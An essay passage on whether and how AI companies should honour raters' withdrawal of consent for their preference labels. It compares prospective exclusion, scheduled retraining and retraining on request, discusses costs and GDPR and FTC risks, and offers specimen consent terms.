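Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, argue that the right to leave a study does not include a right to take back data. They give five reasons for letting people leave without penalty: researchers know more than participants, the burdens are uncertain, participants cannot spread their risks, people's bodies deserve special protection, and the public needs to trust research. These reasons protect someone from having to continue. A right to take back data would need a separate justification, such as privacy, the risk of discrimination, or ownership.

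On this view, raters should be free to stop work whenever they like, but the labels they have already given place no further burden on them. That seems right for someone who regards the work as just a job. It is less convincing for someone who cares what they have helped to build, because the burden may come years later, when the company uses the labels in a product nobody had described to them. For that person, the company's greater knowledge and the uncertainty about future uses still matter after the work ends.

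Helgesson and Johnsson are more favourable to a right to withdraw in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* (2005). They found no explicit argument in ethical guidelines for extending the right to stored samples, but they think autonomy, privacy, integrity and trust can justify it. They also think people may sometimes waive the right. A rater cannot waive the GDPR's right to withdraw consent, so the ethical debate is mainly relevant to what a company should promise beyond its legal duties.

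### Three possible promises

A company can promise prospective exclusion and tell raters before they start that existing models will not change. As Kota argues, this promise is attractive mainly because an auditor can check it. But it has no end date, and a company can keep it while building each new chatbot on one that the rater influenced.

A company can avoid both problems by promising that its next scheduled retraining will exclude the rater's data and start from a model that data never influenced. Because the retraining is scheduled, the rater can hold the company to a date.

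The most ambitious promise is to retrain both the reward model and the chatbot whenever someone withdraws. The company would then stop benefiting from the labels as soon as it could, and would bear the cost of relying on consent that people could take back. This promise comes closest to the principle Hutson and colleagues defend, that withdrawal should also end the data's effect on deployed models.

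Cost is a weak objection to retraining the reward model after each withdrawal, but a strong one to repeating the chatbot's later training. Suppose 60 of a company's 2,000 raters withdraw in a year. At the earlier estimate of $10 a run, retraining the reward model 60 times would cost $600 in computing, plus the staff time to test each new model. If repeating the chatbot's later training cost $100,000 a run, 60 runs would cost $6 million.

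Timing is a bigger problem than money. Sixty withdrawals a year is about one every six days, and preparing a chatbot might take three weeks. By the time the company released a chatbot without the first rater's labels, about three more raters would have withdrawn. The company would have to handle requests in batches, which amounts to scheduled removal.

Retraining on request still makes sense in urgent cases, such as when a reward model exposes someone's choices. Hutson and colleagues similarly want remedies to match the seriousness of the harm. For ordinary withdrawals, scheduled removal is the best promise for a company that retrains often. Prospective exclusion suits a small research group that plans to train only one model, if the group says so.

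### Strategic withdrawal and the people who stay

A company might worry that raters will take their pay and withdraw the next day, or that a competitor will pay them to leave. Under prospective exclusion, these withdrawals would affect only future models, while the two stronger promises would let departing raters change products already in use. Schaefer and Wertheimer point out that researchers can protect themselves by recruiting more people than they need. A company that needs 100,000 labels and expects to lose 3% could collect about 103,100.

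Recruiting extra raters does not protect a company from a mass walkout, and people can reasonably disagree about whether raters should have that much power. Strikers normally withhold future work rather than take back what they have already built. But a strike only works if the employer needs more work, and a company that has finished collecting labels may not, so withdrawing past labels could be the only pressure raters can apply. Where the company relies on consent, its terms could not exclude withdrawals made for this purpose anyway, because Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent whatever their motive.

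If raters who share a view withdraw together, the next model can also become biased against others who hold it. Prospective exclusion delays this effect until the company trains again, while retraining on request leaves no time to find replacements. A fixed schedule gives the company a few weeks to recruit people with similar views or expertise. The company shouldn't use this risk as a reason to refuse a withdrawal. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* that lost scientific value and extra work for researchers cannot override a participant's right to leave. A commercial developer has a weaker case for refusing than a medical researcher, and the developer, not the departing rater, is responsible for representing users fairly.

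### Raters who are afraid to ask

A right to withdraw does little for someone who fears losing work. Schaefer and Wertheimer think it is acceptable for researchers to turn away people who left earlier studies and to pay only those who finish. They compare a participant who quits to a painter who abandons a portrait, whose half-finished work may be worth nothing to the customer.

Neither argument applies well to raters. A volunteer who is turned away misses one study, but a full-time rater could lose their livelihood. Recital 42 of the GDPR states that consent is not freely given if someone cannot withdraw it without detriment, so a vendor that punished withdrawal could undermine the consent of everyone who stayed. Unlike half a portrait, each finished label has value on its own, so the company should pay for it even if the rater later withdraws it. A bonus for completing a project still seems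 fair if the company announces it in advance.

A vendor can reduce raters' fear of withdrawing by having staff who do not assign work handle withdrawals, and by accepting withdrawals after a rater has left. Some people still won't ask, and others will forget that they can, which is why Rothstein and colleagues recommend regular reminders and a time limit, such as five years, on researchers' access to participants' new health records. Participants could then renew their consent.

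An AI company could go further and drop each rater's labels after two years unless that rater agrees to an extension. Nobody would have to identify themselves as an objector. The company would lose some useful data, but probably not much, since developers prefer comparisons of their chatbot's current answers.

### Does a warning leave consent meaningful?

If the terms warn that the company will never remove labels from a trained model, the right to withdraw may seem meaningless. In *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science*, Kaaya (2025) compares two accounts of what gives consent its moral force. Faden and Beauchamp require people to substantially understand what they are agreeing to, which is impossible if future uses are unknown. Miller and Wertheimer instead require a fair procedure, including information that is accurate, accessible and not misleading. Kaaya favours the second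 account, under which people can validly consent to uses that nobody can yet describe.

By that standard, consent is better when the terms plainly warn raters that existing models will stay as they are. A rater who knows this can take it into account when deciding whether to start, while one who has read only "you may withdraw at any time" may expect withdrawal to do far more than it will. Kaaya found this problem in biobank consent documents, where most statements were consistent with the law but could still mislead people about what withdrawal would do.

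The warning also has to be true. A company that tells raters that removal is impossible, when it could retrain its reward model for a few dollars, misleads them in its own favour. It should say that it has chosen not to retrain. Even an accurate warning doesn't make consent freely given if raters must accept it to get any work, and it can't cancel their legal rights.

Some research suggests that the wording of consent terms matters less than what happens after people consent. *The research relationship* (2025) found that UK Biobank participants left decisions about research to the biobank and saw their consent as the start of a continuing relationship. Raters have less reason to be trusting, since they may not know which company uses their labels. They need both precise terms and regular updates on how the company uses their work.

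### Specimen terms

The terms below are for an AI company that relies on consent and follows the earlier timetable, with a new reward model every month and a new chatbot every two months. The longest waits on that timetable are about 34 and 83 days, so promising 40 and 90 days leaves a small margin. A company that retrains less often would need to allow more time.

> We guarantee that you can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, on the page where you agreed to take part, even after you stop working with us. As soon as you withdraw, we guarantee that we will stop training on your labels. If a training run is using them, we will take them out or start the run again. You keep all the pay you have earned, including pay for the labels you withdraw, and we will not give you less work or lower pay because you withdrew. Within 30 days, we promise to delete your stored labels and to tell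 every company that received them from us to do the same, which our contracts require them to do and to confirm to us. We will keep only the payment records that tax law requires, and your rater code on a list that stops us from adding your labels again. Within 40 days, we will stop using every reward model that we trained on your labels. Within 90 days, we will replace every chatbot that we trained with those reward models or with your labels, and we will train the new one from a saved model that your labels never influenced. Within 100 days, we will send you a written report on what we have done. If we miss a date, we will tell you straight away, explain why and give you a new one. We cannot promise to undo every effect of your labels. Our new models may still prefer the answers you chose, because other people chose them too. Your labels may also have affected which answers we showed to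 later raters, and we will keep those raters' labels. We cannot recall public copies of our models or data, or correct models that other people have built from them. You will not be able to confirm the removal by talking to the chatbot. These terms do not limit your legal rights, and we will act sooner if the law requires it.

The list of withdrawn codes in term 4 has a precedent in Sweden. Melham and colleagues report that the LifeGene biobank keeps a minimal record of people who have left so that it doesn't contact them again. Term 5 depends on contracts that the company must sign before it shares any labels. The CNIL recommends that dataset licences require later users to carry out deletions too, and that publishers keep a log of downloads where possible.

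Term 8 matters because a rater has almost no other way to learn what happened. The CNIL advises companies to explain whether they understood a request to cover the training data, the model or both, and how they responded. For rater 4417, who withdrew on 12 April, the company might usefully report that it deleted 500 labels on 20 April, replaced its reward model on 1 May and released a new chatbot on 1 July. The company should also name any recipient that has not confirmed deletion, and disclose if it cannot rule out that an older, published model memorised some of the choices.

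A company that isn't ready to promise terms 6 and 7 could instead say, "We will not change models we have already trained, and we expect to stop using the current ones by the end of next year." That would be a weaker promise than scheduled removal, but clearer than what most raters are told today.

### The risk of promising too much

If a company promises removal but only deletes stored records, raters could sue for breach of contract, although they might struggle to prove their losses. Under the GDPR, a false account of what withdrawal does could mean that raters never gave informed consent, which would call the original training into question too. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on consent.

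In the United States, the main federal risk comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. So if a company used a quick unlearning method and, without testing it, told raters that their influence on the model was gone, an engineer's sincere belief that the method worked would be a poor defence.

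The FTC has also acted against companies that change a promise after collecting data. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. According to the FTC, the company rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held. The settlement barred Gateway from applying such changes retroactively without customers' express consent. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly amending their terms to allow new uses of data, such as AI training, could be unfair or deceptive.

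If a company recruited raters in January with a promise of removal within 90 days, it could offer different terms to people who join in June. It should keep the old promise for the January labels unless those raters actively agree to the change. Emailing them and treating silence as agreement would be risky.

The FTC enforces these rules for consumers. Chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button are clearly consumers, but a company might argue that paid raters are workers instead. In a 2022 policy statement, the commission took the view that its powers protect gig workers regardless of how a company classifies them.

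Saying too little could also mislead people, for example if a vendor advertises a right to withdraw "at any time" but does not mention that trained models will stay in use. The risk is greater when the vendor makes promises on behalf of a customer it does not control. Before it promises that an AI company will retrain by a certain date, the vendor needs a contract that obliges the company to do so by then, and a right to check that it has.
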